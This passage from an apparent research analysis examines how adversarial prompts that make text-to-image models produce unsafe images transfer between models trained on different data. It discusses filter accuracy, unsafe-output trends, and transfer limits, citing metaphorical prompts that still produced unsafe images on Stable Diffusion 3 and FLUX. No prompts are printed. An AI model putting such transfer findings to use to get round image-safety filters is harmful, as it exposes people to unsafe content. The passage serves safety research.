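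The size of the decline is also uncertain. The image filter agreed with human labels on 80% of a test sample, but 85% of that sample was safe, so labelling every image safe would have been more accurate. On a larger sample that included those images, the share the filter flagged as unsafe fell from 17.5% for version 1.5 to 6.5% for XL, while the share flagged by another classifier fell only from 16.3% to 10.1%. The team also chose 400 of its prompts because the images published with them had already been flagged. If those images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, as seems likely, this choice favours the newer versions.

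The trend is the opposite over a longer period and across more developers. *No Safe Dose* ran its prompts on 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points per year. Nudity stayed flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. This is consistent with developers mainly filtering sexual images, but the newer models may also follow prompts better and draw more realistically.

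### What the results predict for transfer

The two studies suggest what to expect when the source and target models have different training data, but neither measured the transfer of automatically found prompts.

Removing sexual images from a target's training data should make sexual prompts transfer less well but have little effect on violent prompts. This pattern appeared when metaphorical prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were tested on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, although an image filter may have caused much of the drop for sexual prompts. If both models learned from lightly filtered web data, small differences in the share of unsafe images should matter little, because the effect of adding more unsafe images levels off. Some prompts should still work on a target trained on carefully filtered data, since even the models trained with 0% unsafe images produced unsafe images for many prompts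 that weren't found by search.

The totals in *No Safe Dose* put an upper limit on transfer between its models. Of the adversarial prompts, 2,053 gave an unsafe image on the 1.2% model and 1,644 on the 0% model, so at most 80% of the prompts that worked on the 1.2% model can also have worked on the 0% model. For prompts from the 9.6% model, the limit is 62%. The true figures could be much lower. Researchers could find them by counting the overlap in the images and labels that the team has released to them.

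Tests of transfer would have to allow for random noise. The team ran 256 prompts on the 0% model with 16 seeds each. Of these prompts, 57% never gave an unsafe image, 40% did so with some seeds and 2% with every seed. Since 15.6% of all the images were unsafe, the prompts that gave at least one unsafe image did so a little over a third of the time on average. A prompt that has just succeeded is more likely to be a reliable one, so it should succeed at least that often when retested with a new seed, but the rate could still be well below 100%.

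The experiment varied how many unsafe images a model saw, but the data hypothesis is about whether two models saw the same ones. The models trained on synthetic and on real images come closest to testing this, because their training sets share no images and both produced many unsafe pictures. But FLUX and Midjourney made most of the synthetic images, and they could have passed on any associations they had learned from the web.

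The released models would also make part of the missing encoder experiment much easier, because the PRX models with CLIP and with T5-Gemma were trained on the same images. Researchers could run prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on both, with ordinary prompts as a control. Comparing the 0% and 9.6% models in the same way would show how much the found prompts depend on unsafe training images.
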